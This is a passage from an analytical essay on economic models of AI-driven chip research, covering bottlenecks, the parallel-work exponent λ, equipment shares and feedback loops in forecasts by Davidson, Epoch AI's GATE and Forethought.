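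The share of tasks that AI automates, f, matters even more. When ρ is negative, research can never exceed (1 ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − 1/ρ) times what people would do alone. At a ρ of −0.5, this limit is 2.4 with a quarter of the tasks automated, 8 with half, and 1,000 with nine-tenths. A forecaster who expects AI to do 90% of chip research should therefore worry that the true figure might be 80%, which would lower the limit to 125.

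Davidson describes the mechanism as a Baumol effect, in which output on an automated task rises so much that the task no longer limits progress, and the tasks with low output become the bottlenecks. The effect is named after the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that the weakest sector can hold back the growth of a whole economy, as The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* recounts. The same formula applies when the scarce input is equipment. For AI software research with a fixed stock of chips and a ρ of −0.2, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the limit at about 30 times the current pace, however many AI researchers there are.

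Davidson's simulation ties f to the size of the largest training run. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, his best guess is that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them. He also assumes that AI can take over chip and software research somewhat more easily than work in the rest of the economy. With ρ at 0 and equipment doing a fixed 30% of chip research, he calculates that AI starts adding more to research growth than the extra people hired after the "wake up" once it does about a quarter of cognitive tasks. Bottlenecks would raise that threshold.

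Benjamin Jones (2025) (not the Charles Jones whose equation Davidson uses) analyses the same kind of model for a laboratory with a fixed budget in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. The laboratory should give a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person. An AI system that costs $10 an hour is therefore worth using in place of a $100-an-hour engineer wherever it works more than a tenth as fast.

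He also derives a result that doesn't require counting AI workers. If machines get slightly better at the tasks they already do, research speeds up in proportion to the machines' share of the research budget. If a chip company spends 20% of its research budget on machines, making them 10% better would speed up research by about 2%. As machines improve, their share of the budget falls, so each further improvement helps less. This share could be found in company accounts, but nobody has directly measured ρ for chip research.

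### What AI does in chip design

Bill Dally gave some of the clearest figures on researcher time in a 2022 talk. Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its standard cells, the small circuits that designers assemble into a chip. This used to take about ten people most of a year. An AI program running on a few GPUs could finish 92% of the cells in a few days, leaving the rest to people. Some of the program's cells were also smaller than the human versions.

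A chip needs all its cells, so drawing the finished ones again wouldn't help. If every cell takes equally long, people still have 8% of the old work to do, and the whole job can be done at most 12.5 times as fast. This is the extreme case of the CES formula, where ρ is so negative that the slowest task limits the overall speed. AI clearly replaced human work here and slightly improved the result, by Nvidia's account, but this was one of the many jobs that go into a GPU.

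Google's work on chip placement is better known and much more disputed. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large blocks on a chip in under six hours, a task that took engineers months. They found that its layouts for Google's own designs were as good as or better than human ones in wire length, power, speed and area. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the system and tested it on public designs. They found that an older search method called simulated annealing and a commercial program generally did better than the rebuilt system.

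Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had skipped the stage where the system learns from earlier chips, and had used far less computation. *Nature* investigated the original paper, let it stand and published an addendum in 2024. That year Google reported that it had used the system in three generations of its TPU chips. In the latest, the system placed 25 blocks, and the wires were on average 6.2% shorter than in the human experts' layouts.

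The dispute is mostly about whether the system beats other software. Outperforming engineers who work by hand is easier, and a commercial program might have saved them as much time. The gain to the chip is also small. Even on the very generous assumption that 6.2% shorter wires give 6.2% more FLOP/$, the gain would equal less than three months of progress at 28% a year.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer code and automatic tests to select the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Google's chip designers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming TPU. However, Google DeepMind also reported that the tools it uses later in the design process had independently found the same saving. The change therefore probably didn't improve the finished chip, and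 I know of no estimate of the engineering time it saved.

Language models can also write circuit designs from a description. In 2025 researchers at Nvidia published a test of 783 problems in writing, checking and debugging circuits, all written by experienced hardware engineers. The best models solved no more than 34% of the design-writing problems at the first attempt. Those models are now old, so the score is weak evidence about current ones. In 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent had turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. Verkor tested the design in simulation, using a manufacturing model made for universities. People would have taken much longer, so the result is evidence that AI can speed up engineering. Many similar processors already exist, so it isn't evidence that AI can design a better chip.

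AI has saved a good deal of time on particular design tasks, but the measured improvements to chips are small. None of these results measures what share of all chip research AI could do, which is the most important input to the CES model. They also don't show that companies used the saved time to improve chips faster, since companies could instead have employed fewer engineers or designed more products.

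### Does it matter who does the research?

The main argument for treating AI and human work as equivalent is that the equation concerns the work done, regardless of who does it. If an AI system and an engineer produce the same circuit, the chip runs equally fast. The human researchers in the historical record weren't interchangeable either. Davidson's spending series combines the work of physicists, chemists and equipment designers, and the dollar total still seems informative about progress.

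Companies were also automating chip research long before modern AI. Engineers drew early chips by hand, and software now does most of the placing and wiring. Davidson's r comes from decades when companies kept automating tasks, so it already includes the effects of some automation. Similarly, he thinks the task model, with bottlenecks included, can explain a good part of the last 150 years of economic growth through automation, and that AI would continue that process much faster.

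I find this more convincing for gradual automation than for a sudden addition of a million AI workers. Design software took over tasks one at a time, and engineers had years to learn new ones. In Davidson's simulation, companies automate a task as soon as AI can do it and there are enough chips to run the AI.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, treat AI as equipment, which avoids the question of how much human research work it equals. In their model, AI makes computing power more useful in research, so laboratories buy more computing power per scientist. They estimated the effect from 151 computer-vision systems published between 2012 and 2021. If AI spread through all American research, they calculate, productivity growth could nearly double. That effect would be large, but far smaller than any obtained by adding millions of AI researchers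 to the human ones. However, they studied AI research and mention chip design only as an example of a field that uses AI.

One argument against counting AI work as human research work is that AI and people are good at different things. An AI system may write circuit code very quickly but be poor at deciding which circuit is worth designing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that AI gets better at narrow optimisation problems without getting better at broader work. The CES model can handle uneven skills, but only if the forecaster knows which tasks AI can't do, and a single number of researcher-equivalents doesn't show which tasks those are.

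Factory knowledge is a harder problem. A process engineer may know from experience that a certain machine drifts after maintenance, or that a recipe works in one factory and fails in another. Much of this knowledge stays within the company, and some of it is unwritten. AI systems could learn it if companies gave them the factory's records and let them work alongside engineers, but that would take time. Davidson's model makes the simplifying assumption that all human research work is cognitive, and he suggests counting physical work as equipment.

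Chip designers can also check AI's work much more easily than process engineers can. A computer can test whether a circuit gives the right answers, so an AI system can try thousands of versions and keep the best. All the examples above rely on checks of this kind. An engineer with an idea for a new transistor has to wait for a factory to make it before measuring it, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that wait.

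Most of the evidence on AI work comes from chip design, but Davidson's spending series misses much of the research in that field. Adding AI circuit designers to the series assumes that they can do the work of process engineers.

A forecaster could instead count only design research, for both people and AI. If 30,000 people design AI chips, a tenth of the 300,000 in the earlier example, the same 42,000 researcher-equivalents would raise research effort by 140% instead of 14%. If design research caused all the past gains, FLOP/$ would at first grow 2.4 times as fast as before, compared with 1.14 times in the industry-wide calculation. Dally's low estimate of manufacturing's contribution gives some support to this narrower count. However, designers had better manufacturing processes to work with throughout, and AI that can only design chips would not develop the next processes.

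## What limits the gain from adding researchers

If the chip industry added ten times as many researchers, it would get less than ten times as much research done in the following year. Some of the newcomers would repeat each other's work, and others would have to wait for a result or for their turn on a machine. A forecaster who counts AI systems as extra researchers therefore also needs the parallel-work exponent λ, which captures these losses, and the share of research that consists of equipment, test wafers and computation, which extra researchers don't bring with them.

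We can learn little about either number from the history of chips, because research effort grew fairly steadily and companies bought more equipment as they hired more people. Steady growth lets us estimate only r, which is λ divided by β. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.19 gives an r of 5.2, and so does a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.077. Both pairs imply 26% annual growth in FLOP/$ when research grows 5% a year, but very different results when research effort suddenly jumps.

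### A year of tenfold effort

Suppose research effort has always grown 5% a year, and for one year the industry does m times as much research as it otherwise would. If λ is below 1, Davidson's running total needs an adjustment, which he gives in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*: raise each year's research to the power λ before adding it to the total. The result can be called effective research. The effect on FLOP/$ then follows in four steps:

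1. Raising a quantity to the power λ multiplies its growth rate by λ, so each year's effective research grows at 5% × λ.
2. The running total grows at the same rate, so a normal year adds 0.05 × λ of the existing total.
3. A year with m times the usual effort adds m^λ times as much. The total is multiplied by 1 + 0.05 × λ × m^λ.
4. FLOP/$ is proportional to the total raised to the power 1/β, and 1/β equals 5.2/λ.

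Putting these together,

rise in FLOP/$ = (1 + 0.05 × λ × m^λ)^(5.2/λ)

With ten times the research effort and a λ of 1, total effective research grows by half, and FLOP/$ rises 8.2-fold (1.5^5.2). With a λ of 0.4, ten times the effort adds only 2.5 times as much effective research as normal effort would. The total then grows by 5% instead of 2%, and FLOP/$ rises 1.9-fold.

| λ | β | Normal effort | Doubled | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
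|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 11,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 108 |
| 0.4 | 0.077 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.14 | 0.027 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The "Normal effort" column is the same in every row, and even doubling effort for a year would make a difference that's hard to detect in noisy chip data. The rows differ greatly only for increases in effort much larger than any on record, such as the one a large AI workforce would bring.

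The top right figure also shows why a λ of 1 is hard to believe for very large jumps in research. The industry would have to do five times as much research in twelve months as in its entire history, with no loss from crowding. A λ of 1 may still be a reasonable simplification when research grows by a few percent a year.

All these figures assume that people, machines and test wafers increase together, that new researchers are useful from the first day, that chips benefit from the research within the year, and that physical limits don't slow progress. Relaxing any of these assumptions would lower the gains.

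If the extra effort continues, λ affects how soon the gains arrive more than how large they eventually are. Suppose effort jumps tenfold and then keeps growing at 5% a year from its new level. After ten years, FLOP/$ has risen about 35,000-fold if λ is 1 and 310-fold if λ is 0.4, compared with 13-fold without the jump. But in both cases FLOP/$ eventually settles at about 160,000 times its old trend, because the long-run gain in the equation is 10^r. The lower λ comes with a lower β, so research gets harder more slowly and progress stays above its old pace for longer.

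Davidson notes that a stronger penalty for parallel work, represented by a lower λ, lengthens the lag after research spending speeds up. In his "wake up" scenario, where spending growth rises from 5% to 17%, FLOP/$ rises 79-fold in ten years if λ is 1, 46-fold if λ is 0.7, and 26-fold if λ is 0.4. The penalty is milder in this scenario than after a sudden jump in spending because spending takes about fourteen years to grow tenfold.

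### How researchers estimate λ

To separate λ from β, researchers need data in which effort rose and fell enough to show how progress responded. Erdil and colleagues found their best data in computer chess. They fitted the equation to the history of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and compared it with a version in which λ was 0, meaning that the program improved at a rate that didn't depend on effort.

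They fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The version with a free λ made the unseen data about 16 times as probable as the other version did (a difference of 2.79 in log-likelihood), which they call a slight advantage. So even the best available data are only weak evidence that effort mattered at all, and they are not enough to estimate λ precisely. Stockfish also improved unusually sharply in 2020, when it adopted a neural network to evaluate positions, and a single jump of that kind can strongly affect a fit.

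The Stockfish data also show that simply dividing growth rates can give a badly wrong r. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the research inputs 23%, so division gives an r of 2.4, while the full fit gave about 0.8. If Davidson's division overestimated r for chips by the same factor, r would be about 1.8 instead of 5.2. I see no particular reason to expect the same error in chips, where the record is much longer and research has grown more steadily, but the Stockfish result is a good reason not to treat 5.2 as precise.

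The one change in chip research growth that bears on λ is a slowdown in yearly spending growth, from about 10% in the early decades to about 4% after 2000. When λ is low, effective research accumulates slowly, so the early decades make up more of today's total and a slowdown in spending growth takes longer to affect FLOP/$. If spending growth had dropped from 10% to 4% in 2000, FLOP/$ growth would have fallen by 40% by 2015 with a λ of 1, but by only 24% with a λ of 0.4.

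FLOP/$ growth fell from 61% per year before 2008 to between 23% and 28% afterwards. Both values of λ therefore predict too small a slowdown, and the lower value is further off. I treat this as weak evidence for a high λ, because other changes, such as the end of the move to larger wafers, also slowed progress.

The table of jumps keeps r at 5.2 in every row, which is correct if research has always grown steadily. But given the slowdown in spending, the same calculation shows that a λ of 0.4 would lower the r that fits the recent GPU data by about a fifth, to 4.2. The gain from a tenfold year would then be even smaller than the table shows.

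### Why *GATE* uses 0.14

The λ of 0.14 in *GATE* comes from the Stockfish estimate of about 0.4 for research labour, which Epoch AI used for both software and hardware. Epoch AI says it relies only weakly on this estimate and chose it because Stockfish had by far the best data. A chess program is a poor stand-in for chip manufacturing because developers can test a change to Stockfish by having a computer play thousands of games, while engineers developing a new manufacturing process have to make real wafers.

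When research spending rises by 10%, labour rises by only about 3.5%, presumably because companies competing for scarce engineers mostly push up their pay. That is why 0.4 is multiplied by 0.35 to give 0.14. Tenfold spending therefore buys 10^0.35, or 2.2, times as much labour, which makes progress that year 2.2^0.4, or 1.4, times as fast.

With an exponent of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10%, and a company would have to spend about 140 times as much to double the pace. With an exponent of 0.4, doubling the pace would take 5.7 times as much research labour.

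Which exponent applies to AI depends on how research labour increases. If companies spend more on a fixed pool of human engineers, 0.14 may be about right. If AI systems provide ten times as much research labour, 0.4 is the better choice, because engineers' pay no longer limits the increase and 0.14 reflects a shortage of people that AI would have removed. Computing power could become scarce instead, but there is no reason to expect its price to respond to demand exactly as engineers' pay does.

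Epoch AI recognises part of this, arguing that measuring research by total investment makes more sense as AI reduces the need for human labour. It also says that users who expect people to remain a bottleneck can lower λ. But the default λ stays at 0.14 throughout a simulation, even as AI takes over more of the work.

*GATE* needs several other numbers to simulate chip progress:

| Setting for chip research | Default | Range |
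|---|---|---|
| FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware, at the start | 10^18 | 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Highest achievable value | 10^23 | 10^21 to 10^25 |
| Yearly research spending, at the start | $100 billion | $10 billion to $1 trillion |
| λ, for money | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 |
| β | 0.077 | 0.01 to 1 |
| θ, overall research productivity | 0.192 | 0.001 to 1,000 |

The spending figure comes from a rough rule. Epoch AI took Intel's 2022 research budget of $17.5 billion and assumed that the second-largest company spent half as much, the third a third as much, and so on through 100 companies. This adds up to about $90 billion, which it rounded up. TechInsights' figures imply similar industry totals of around $100 billion in 2023.

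The ranges for λ and β are wide. The lowest λ combines an exponent of 0.25 for labour with a factor of 0.25 for the amount of labour that money buys, while the highest sets both to 1. For β, Epoch AI allows roughly a factor of ten either way. If a user varies the two independently, λ/β can range from about 0.06 to 100, although Epoch AI derived β from an estimate of r that ranges only from 4.3 to 7.1. A sensible test of the model would change λ and β together so that their ratio stays near Davidson's estimate.

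Changing λ would also require adjusting θ, which Epoch AI chose so that FLOP/$ initially grows 27.5% a year. The model raises yearly spending, which is $100 billion, to the power λ, so increasing λ from 0.14 to 0.4 with the default θ would multiply the initial growth rate by more than 700.

### Equipment and test wafers

So far, the larger research effort has included ten times as much of every input. An AI workforce would add researchers, but no extra machines for the development line, wafers for experiments or computers for simulating new designs.

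I know of no published figure for the share of chip research spending that goes to salaries. Davidson's simulation assumes that 30% goes to equipment, which leaves 70% for people, but this split is not measured from company budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes a similar gap for AI companies, listing the division of their research spending among people, data and computing as one of the biggest unknowns about them.

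The next table shows how much the labour share matters. In it, research labour rises tenfold for one year while everything else follows its usual trend. If labour accounts for 70% of research, tenfold labour raises the total input by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five. This calculation corresponds to a ρ of 0 in the formula for automated tasks, so extra labour can partly make up for missing equipment.

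| Labour's share of research | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

With a λ of 1, reducing labour's share from 100% to 70% lowers the year's gain in FLOP/$ from 8.2-fold to 3.2-fold. With a λ of 0.4, the same change has a much smaller effect. A forecaster can therefore arrive at a gain of about 1.6-fold by assuming either that parallel work causes heavy losses or that labour is a small part of research.

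Extra labour may also be a worse substitute for equipment than the table assumes. With a 70% labour share and a ρ of −0.5, ten times as much labour raises total research 3.7-fold instead of fivefold. At a λ of 1, FLOP/$ then rises 2.4-fold instead of 3.2-fold. If every researcher needed a fixed amount of equipment, the extra researchers would add nothing and FLOP/$ would rise 1.3-fold, as usual.

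Applying both penalties can count the same loss twice. Suppose researchers estimate λ from a period when a company hired more engineers but didn't expand its laboratories. The engineers would get in each other's way partly because they shared equipment, so the estimate would already include some of the loss from the equipment shortage. The Stockfish figure could include a similar effect if developers had to share computers for testing. It's safer to combine a low labour share with a λ that describes growth in all inputs together.

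Equipment probably matters most in manufacturing research. Engineers developing a new process make test wafers, measure them, change the recipe and try again. Suppose a development line can handle 1,000 test wafers a month and the company increases its engineers from 500 to 5,000. Each engineer's share falls from two wafers a month to one every five months. The larger team can plan experiments and analyse results more carefully, but it can't run more experiments until the company expands the line.

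I know of no public figures for how many wafers and machine-hours it takes to develop a typical new process from start to finish, though they would help. Davidson leaves related questions open, including how much money the field could usefully spend and how far abundant AI labour could relieve its bottlenecks. Engineers who run development lines could probably answer these questions better than anyone fitting curves to industry totals.

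In chip design, the equivalent of a test wafer is often a simulation, and companies can buy more computers faster than they can expand a factory. But AI researchers would compete with those simulations for computing power.

### Could AI reduce the penalty?

Davidson's simulation calls λ the "parallelization penalty", a confusing name because a lower number means a harsher penalty. In an online discussion titled *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's report, lowered λ from 0.7 to 0.1 and left the other best-guess settings alone. This delayed the simulated date by which AI could do all cognitive tasks from 2040 to about 2045.

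How much a lower λ delays full automation depends on the simulation's other settings. With Davidson's aggressive settings, full automation comes in 2027 when λ is 0.7 and two years later when λ is 0.1. With his conservative settings, the delay is more than five years. These results are for the whole simulation, so they don't show how much of the delay comes from slower chip progress.

A λ of 0.1 is very pessimistic. It implies that ten times the research effort speeds up progress by only 26%, and that doubling the pace takes about a thousand times the effort. Kannegieter expects a harsh penalty mainly because rival companies work towards the same goals and keep their findings secret. He adds that private investors don't always put money where it would do most for research.

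AI could reduce the penalty by sharing information much better than people do. Thousands of copies of one system might work almost like a single researcher, because each copy would immediately learn what the others had found. Kannegieter accepts that this could help within a company. But companies such as Microsoft and Google, or Apple and Huawei, would not merge their AI workforces, so their systems would still repeat each other's work.

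Competition wastes effort, but that doesn't by itself make λ low. Suppose three companies do exactly the same research, so two-thirds of the industry's work is wasted. If each multiplies its effort by ten, the waste is still two-thirds, and the industry makes ten times as many discoveries. In the equation, this duplication lowers θ, the overall productivity of research, and leaves λ at 1. λ falls below 1 only if the wasted share grows as the companies add researchers.

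A thousand copies of the same AI system might all think of the same twenty ideas, while a thousand people with different training would come up with more. A company could assign its copies to different problems, but a person or an AI system would have to decide which problems to pursue and combine the results. Both jobs get harder as the number of teams grows. I find it plausible that AI would share discoveries better than people but produce fewer distinct ideas, so I wouldn't assume that λ goes up.

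AI has a bigger advantage if it works faster, because the penalty applies to people who work at the same time and can't see one another's unfinished results. A team that thinks ten times as fast can do ten years of work in one year, with each step building on the last. In the equation, this adds ten normal years of effective research to the total, without the m^λ term. If everything else in research also ran ten times as fast, FLOP/$ would rise 8.2-fold in the year at a λ of 1 and 10.7-fold at a λ of 0.4.

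Experiments would not speed up as much as thinking. Suppose thinking takes half of each round of research and waiting for test wafers takes the other half. A team that thinks ten times as fast then finishes each round in 55% of the original time, so it completes 1.8 times as many rounds in a year. FLOP/$ rises about 1.6-fold in that year instead of the usual 1.3-fold, whether λ is 1 or 0.4.

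## The loop in which better chips do more chip research

AI researchers run on chips, so better chips would increase their number. If developers spend a fixed amount each year on computing power for chip research, doubling FLOP/$ lets them run twice as many AI workers, who then help to develop the next chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Better chips would lead to such an explosion only if the AI workforce grows faster than research gets harder.

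### When progress accelerates

At an r of 5.2, each doubling of FLOP/$ takes 14% more research than the one before. If AI does all of that research, each doubling also doubles the workforce, so the next doubling takes 57% as long (1.14 / 2). If each doubling instead took twice as much research as the last, FLOP/$ would double at fixed intervals. If it took more than twice as much, progress would slow down.

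The equation gives the same condition for any λ and β:

1. Start from growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ, where A is FLOP/$ and I is the research done in a year.
2. If the number of AI workers is proportional to FLOP/$, then I = k × A, where k is a constant.
3. Substituting gives growth rate of A = θ × k^λ × A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as chips improve if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

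*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes semiconductors as an industry where steady progress takes ever more research effort, but this applies when the research workforce doesn't depend on the chips it produces. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as chips improve, even at Davidson's very low β of 0.19. AI research adds λ to the exponent, making it λ − β.

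An r above 1 doesn't determine how fast FLOP/$ would grow in the first years. The next table starts when AI has just replaced the human workforce one for one and FLOP/$ is growing at 28% a year. The last column gives the date at which FLOP/$ becomes infinite in the equation. Real chips would reach physical limits first, so the date only indicates how quickly the growth rate climbs.

| λ | β | r | First doubling | Second doubling | Equation reaches infinity after |
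|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | – | – | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | Never |
| 0.14 | 0.077 | 1.8 | 2.4 years | 2.3 years | 57 years |
| 0.4 | 0.077 | 5.2 | 2.2 years | 1.8 years | 11 years |
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

The row with a λ of 0.14 uses *GATE*'s default exponents. It passes the test, but for a decade or more, someone watching chip prices couldn't distinguish it from having no loop. The last two rows have the same r, but one takes two and a half times as long as the other to reach infinity.

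The size of the AI workforce at the start matters just as much. Suppose λ is 1 and r is 5.2. If AI takes over when it can do only a tenth of the research that people do now, FLOP/$ would at first grow at 2.8% a year, and the first doubling would take 19 years. If the AI workforce could do ten times as much research as people do now, the first doubling would take ten weeks.

The number of AI workers also wouldn't stay exactly proportional to FLOP/$. *GATE* points out that better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware designs affect only new purchases. It assumes that about 30% of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. With constant yearly spending, the chips in use would add up to 1.7 years' worth of purchases at the current FLOP/$ if FLOP/$ grew 28% a year, but only 0.85 years' worth if it grew 88%. The AI workforce would therefore grow more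 slowly than FLOP/$ as progress accelerated, unless developers spent more.

### The strength of the chip loop

AI can replace the people in chip research more easily than it can replace the machines and test wafers. If AI labour makes up a share s of the research input and everything else stays fixed, research grows in proportion to A^s instead of A. The condition becomes r × s > 1, and we can call r × s the strength of the loop.

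Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate this strength in four steps:

1. They begin with an r of about 5, from Davidson's 2023 report, and assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research. That gives 3.
2. Better chips also let developers train more capable AI systems, so each FLOP spent on research gets more done. This roughly doubles the figure to 6.
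3. Returns fall as researchers use up the easier improvements, which lowers it to perhaps 4.
4. Some experts think the current way of making chips is close to fundamental limits. They lower the figure again by an unstated amount but still consider it "comfortably above 1".

They estimate about a 65% chance that this loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, setting aside obstacles such as regulation. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

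The second step rests on an estimate by Davidson that doubling the size of a training run doubles what an AI system gets done per FLOP between once and twice. They use the lower end. That is cautious as far as it goes, but it assumes that a more capable system is more productive at chip research to the same degree as at other work. The step hardly matters if r is 5.2. It matters a great deal at the lower values of r that come from other readings of the same history:

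| Reading of the history | r | Strength with a 60% labour share | Strength if capability gains double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's fit | 5.2 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Research caused half of past gains | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Dividing growth rates overstates r as much as it did for Stockfish | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Only Nvidia's research counts | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Research caused a quarter of past gains | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

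Every row passes if capability gains double the strength. Without those gains, the bottom two rows fail and the middle one barely passes. Someone who doubts that chip research would accelerate therefore has to doubt both the 5.2 figure and the benefit from more capable AI.

Even if the loop is too weak to keep growth accelerating, it can still raise the growth rate. Suppose r is 1.5, the labour share is 60%, and equipment and other inputs keep growing as they did before AI. Chip progress would then gradually settle at four times the rate it would have if human labour had kept growing at the same pace as those inputs. If r were 1.3, the multiple would be 1.8.

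The table also assumes that labour's share stays at 60% however many AI workers there are, which corresponds to a ρ of 0 in the formula for automated tasks. If ρ is −0.5 and equipment stays fixed, extra labour contributes less and less. A tenfold increase in AI labour then lowers labour's share to 32% and, at an r of 5.2, lowers the strength of the loop from 3.1 to 1.7. A fortyfold increase, which takes only a little over five doublings of FLOP/$, lowers the strength to 1. On these assumptions, acceleration would therefore stop long before growth became anything like infinite.

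*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a similar "growth spurt" in AI software. If a system depends on two processes and AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. The same reasoning applies to computing hardware. Suppose arithmetic and memory each account for half the cost of a computing job, and AI researchers make only the arithmetic cheaper. The cost of the job can then fall by at most half, whatever the value of r for arithmetic.

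### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought, a research organisation that has published several of Davidson's later papers, describes three loops, the second of which is chip research. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training methods that produce the next AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more factories and more chips. The first two loops don't need robots, at least by Forethought's definition.

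| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new AI system: about three months | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Bringing new designs into factories and making chips: many months | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 90% |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill combine loops by adding the loops' strengths. This works because the effective size of an AI workforce is the product of software efficiency, FLOP/$ and money spent, and the continuous growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. Suppose AI research effort is growing at 10% a year and both software and chips have a loop strength of 0.6. Software efficiency and FLOP/$ then each grow at 6%, so with constant spending the AI workforce grows at 12%. Because this is faster than the original 10%,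 growth speeds up, although neither loop alone would have been strong enough to speed it up.

If the two loops were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one would be strong enough by itself, and including the cases where they succeed only together would raise the overall chance of success further. Forethought's estimate is lower, at 75%, presumably because the two loops could fail for the same reason. For example, greater intelligence may not help much with research, which would weaken both. Forethought acknowledges that these numbers are guesses, but the adjustment is in the right direction.

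The high figure for chip production has little to do with Davidson's r, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories. That alone gives the loop a strength of 1, before any improvement in the robots themselves. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect such improvement, so they think the loop would accelerate unless raw materials became much harder to extract. They compare it with human history, in which a larger population also grew more food and had more ideas about farming. By their figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Population growth has since slowed, mainly because people chose to have fewer children, which the equation would not have predicted.

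Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, turn the addition rule into a general theory. In their model, research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. A second loop runs through the economy, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the mathematics using a matrix of how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input. The test is whether the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

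In one of their simulations, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model still reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. The addition rule helps explain how so little automation outside software could matter. If AI did 5% of chip research at an r of 5.2, the chip loop would have a strength of 0.26, and software would need a strength of only 0.74 to bring the total to 1. Their simulation also includes the economic loop, so this calculation doesn't reconstruct their result.

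They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. This is compatible with the stall after a fortyfold increase in AI labour, which happens because the remaining 40% of the research input never grows. If AI could also operate the development line, or if a richer economy paid for more lines, the stall would come later or not at all. The disagreement about bottlenecks is therefore largely about how soon AI could do or finance the physical part of chip research.

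These papers are less independent than they look. Forethought's chip estimate and β in *GATE* both start from Davidson's 5.2, so the papers' agreement that r is above 1 doesn't count as three separate findings. An error in the 2023 fit would affect all of them.

### What the simulations do with chips

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes the whole loop. It uses an r of 5.2 and a 70% share for labour, so the chip loop starts with a strength of about 3.6, well above the threshold.

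Even so, better chips probably account for a small part of the model's rapid transition. Effective compute has to rise 10,000-fold in the three years or so between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. In three years, FLOP/$ would rise 2.3-fold at its old pace of 28% a year, or 14-fold at 88% a year, a rate Davidson expected only after a long surge in research. Software and larger budgets would have to supply the remaining factor of more than 4,000 in the slower case and 700 in the faster one. A large error in r could therefore leave the three-year estimate nearly unchanged.

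*GATE* models the loop through spending, without counting AI researchers. As AI does more of the economy's work, output rises, and part of it goes into chip research. An imaginary planner chooses how much the world spends on research, computing and factories to make people as well off as possible over the long run. Epoch AI warns that this could make the predicted progress too fast, because the planner counts every benefit of research, while a real company earns only some of them. Users can correct for this by making the planner undervalue research by a chosen factor.

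Chip progress in *GATE* nevertheless responds little to the loop. If research spending rises in proportion to FLOP/$, a tenfold improvement in chips raises the growth rate of FLOP/$ by only 16% under the default exponents. The model also slows progress as chips approach a ceiling, by default 100,000 times the starting value, which lowers the growth rate by a fifth over the first tenfold improvement. Together, the two effects lower the growth rate by about 7%. Chips in *GATE* would therefore improve more and more slowly from the start, even though the model's r of 1.8 passes the test.

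Using the labour exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.14, the first tenfold improvement would raise the growth rate by about 68%, after accounting for the ceiling. The choice of exponent therefore determines whether the chip loop in *GATE* accelerates, and the labour exponent is a better fit for research done by AI.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, compares the condition with recent data. It concerns "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Its main calculation holds computing power fixed, and an extended version lets AI companies buy more as their output grows. Neither version includes research to improve chips, so the conclusion applies to software.

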